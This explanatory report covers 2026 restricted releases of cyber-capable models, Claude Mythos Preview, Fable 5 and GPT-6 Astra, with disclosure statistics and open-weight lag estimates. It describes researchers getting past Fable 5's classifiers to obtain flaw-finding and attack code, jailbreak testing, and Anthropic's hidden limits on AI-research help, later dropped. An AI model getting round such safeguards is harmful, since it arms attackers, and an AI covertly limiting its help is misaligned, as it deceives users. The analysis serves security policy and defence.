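Account checks and hidden reasoning slow down people who copy a model that is already on sale. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also limited their most capable models, or those models' riskiest functions, to selected users so that people who defend computer systems would have a head start over attackers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the arrangement, under which these organisations would search their own programs and open-source software for security flaws.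 Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and lay in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and some of those developers might not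 be careful about who used their models.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like this to the public. Eighteen days later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as the restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. In Fable 5, classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it told users each time. Organisations in Project Glasswing got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity restriction.

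*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its hidden limits on help with AI research by the day after the release. *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable 5 now refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and notifies the user.

This kind of restriction works only if the classifiers can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and did not find one. However, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short trial. Then researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government responded with export controls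 that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws, so the bypass had not unlocked anything unique to Fable 5. Anthropic still trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The episode showed the kind of control that OpenAI had cited when it chose an API for GPT-3. It also showed that customers can lose access to a withheld model overnight for reasons unrelated to anything they did.

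Anthropic has since made access less dependent on invitations. On 6 October it opened a larger programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. All three include its strongest models, among them Claude Mythos 5.1. The Glasswing organisations move to a level called Specialized Access.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's restriction applied more to a function than to a model. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", a level of cyber ability in its safety policy. A model reaches this level if, without a person guiding it, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal.

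By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

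OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems are supposed to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme.

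### What the defenders fixed

The best results came from organisations that searched their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic said in May that its partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, but it did not say how many they had fixed.

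Progress has been slower in open-source software, which Anthropic searches itself. It sends some of the flaws to outside security firms to check, reports others directly, and then depends on the software's maintainers, often volunteers, to write a fix. The May figures for reports and fixes come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded them, and the November figures from the dashboard itself:

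| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for a fix tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in those 164 days, or about 23 a week. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years. The backlog may be somewhat smaller than it appears, because Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers don't announce, and some reports will prove mistaken. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before anyone outside the company had checked them.

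Anthropic (2026) calls human review the step that limits the rate of disclosure. In May it had said some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. A longer period of restricted release would therefore help open-source projects only if they also had more people to fix the flaws.

Attackers can also find flaws by studying fixes, which open-source projects often publish in their code before users receive the update. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model turned published fixes that Firefox users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A model that cannot find a flaw by itself may still be able to exploit one that a published fix reveals.

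### Checking Anthropic's figures

Critics questioned both the numbers and the motive. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move", complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and objected that Anthropic asked the public to trust it without seeing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests at least partly support Anthropic on that point, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks. But carrying out an attack is a different skill from finding a flaw, and Anthropic itself found that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report.

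About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. Anthropic had withdrawn another 245 findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he considered AI very useful for finding them.

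His count is consistent with the high share of findings that outside firms confirm, which was 94% in November, because those firms count a flaw as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer has no reason to fix it. The share of valid findings therefore overstates how many new, useful warnings the maintainers received, and Claude's severity ratings probably overstate how urgent those warnings were.

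Anthropic can't publish the details of an unfixed flaw without helping attackers, so it publishes a hash, a short code computed from those details. Changing one letter of the details would change the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw. When Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. A match proves that Anthropic had the details when it published the hash, but not that the flaw was real or serious. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it listed the hash.

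Restricted release also excludes many people who need protection. The launch partners included some of the world's richest technology companies, which already employed large security teams. After the export controls, the American government let an approved set of US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 first, while foreign partners waited. Jeremy Howard had warned in 2019 that withholding GPT-2 would keep it from small organisations that wanted to build defences. The exclusion matters less when a partner fixes widely used software such as Firefox or Linux, but a small hospital or a foreign utility still gets no help with software that only it runs.

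The commercial motive is clearer than it was in 2019, when OpenAI was not selling GPT-2. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their credits ran out. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, still twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. But Anthropic gave up sales to the general public for two months, and the flaws that were fixed were real whatever its motives.

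### Compared with GPT-2

An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, says the launch came from "OpenAI's early playbook", meaning its handling of GPT-2. The resemblance is closer in the publicity than in the substance:

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Mythos Preview and Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Fluent samples and a list of possible misuses | Working attacks on real, widely used software |
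| What the developer published first | Technical paper, smallest model, code for generating text | Test results and, from Anthropic, details of some fixed flaws |
| Wider release | All the weights, after nine months | Access with cybersecurity safeguards, no weights |
| Who could build an equal | Students with about $50,000 of donated computing | Leading developers |
| What defenders did with the time | Built detectors, studied whether readers believed the text | Found and fixed software flaws |

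The evidence of danger is much stronger in 2026. OpenAI could only guess how people might misuse GPT-2, but a software maintainer can run an attack that Mythos wrote and see whether it works. Anthropic and OpenAI published less, however, and released no small version of their 2026 models, so outsiders have to judge the models by the developers' tests, the work of a few chosen evaluators and the flaws that become public.

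Delay is also more useful against software attacks than against fake text. Detectors always missed some of GPT-2's writing. A good patch removes a software flaw for everyone who installs it, and it keeps working after attackers get a better model.

### How to measure a lag

The head start ends when people outside the developer's control have a model that is just as good. For open-weight models, researchers usually measure this as a lag. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, takes the release date of an open model and subtracts the date on which a closed model first scored at least as high:

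$$\text{lag} = D_{\text{open}} - D_{\text{closed}}$$

Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. For example, Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. The first closed model in Epoch AI's data to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out five months earlier, on 18 November 2025.

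Small errors in the scores can change this result a lot. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score were 149, GPT-5 would have passed it in August 2025, more than eight months before Kimi's release. If it were 159, Kimi would have been level with the best closed models in the week it was released. Some of the error probably affects all the models in the same direction, so their order is more certain than these extremes suggest. Even so, a difference of one month between two estimates means little.

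A lag also measures how long open models took to match an older closed model. Epoch found an average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An open developer that has just matched a four-month-old model may therefore need more than four months to match the newest one.

In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June, was the best open-weight model it had tested for cyber skills. On short, narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of seven months. In earlier internal tests, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months. Open models are also cheaper to run. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance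 from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders have less time to prepare.

AISI based its range on one leading open model, and the range depends on which closed model that open model most resembles. In October, Epoch AI estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months, using GLM-5.3 and its own index. The two sets of tests differ, so the higher figure does not show that the gap widened after July.

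Neither estimate gives a date when an open model will match Mythos Preview, because the length of a lead is known only once somebody has caught up. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. No published test seems to have shown an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview by early November, seven months after the announcement. Closed rivals were faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and AISI ranked both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen.

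### How much time defenders get

Suppose that an equally capable open-weight model appears *L* months after the restricted release, and that a defender gets access *d* months after it. The defender then has *L* − *d* months of protected time. Finding a flaw is not enough, because someone also has to confirm it, write a fix and get users to install it. If that takes three months, roughly the 90 days that researchers conventionally allow before publishing a flaw, the defender has to find the flaw at least three months before the open model arrives:

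| When the defender begins | Protected time, 4-month lag | Time left to find flaws | Protected time, 7-month lag | Time left to find flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At restricted release | 4 months | 1 month | 7 months | 4 months |
| At general release, 1 month later | 3 months | None | 6 months | 3 months |
| At general release, 2 months later | 2 months | None | 5 months | 2 months |

With a four-month lag, starting early gives the defender one month to search instead of none. With a seven-month lag, it adds one or two months of searching. Faster repairs help everyone. If repairs took one month instead of three, even a defender who began two months late would have one month to search with a four-month lag and four months with a seven-month lag.

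Anthropic's general release came nine weeks after the restricted one, close to the last row of the table. But Fable 5 passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so general release did not give outside defenders the ability they needed. A security team that first got access through the enlarged October programme had waited six months. If the lag was seven months, the team would have had one month of protected time. If it was four months, an open model would already have been available for two months.

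The calculation assumes the danger starts when an open model arrives. It could start sooner if attackers get through a closed model's safeguards, steal its weights, or use a weaker model to exploit published fixes. But a jump as large as Mythos Preview's may take longer than average to match, which would give defenders more time than either lag suggests.

### What a lag cannot reveal

Independent work can produce a short lag, although one is often taken as a sign of copying. Two companies could each release an open-weight model four months after a closed one. The first might have started its project a year earlier, using published research and its own data, while the second might have waited for the closed model, collected its answers through an API and trained on them. An investigator would need training records, account logs or traces in the models' outputs to distinguish the two cases.

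A lag measured from the release date also depends on how long the closed developer waits to release a finished model, not just on how fast a rival works. If the developer finishes a model in January and starts selling it in April, a rival that matches it in August is four months behind by release date and seven months behind by completion date.

Restricted release could in principle separate the two explanations, since a rival cannot distil a model it cannot query. If open models caught up with restricted models as quickly as with models on general sale, copying would be a less likely explanation for the speed. Mythos Preview was a poor test, because Anthropic put the same class of model on general sale after nine weeks, and American agencies have accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. A rival that caught up in the autumn would have had months to copy it.
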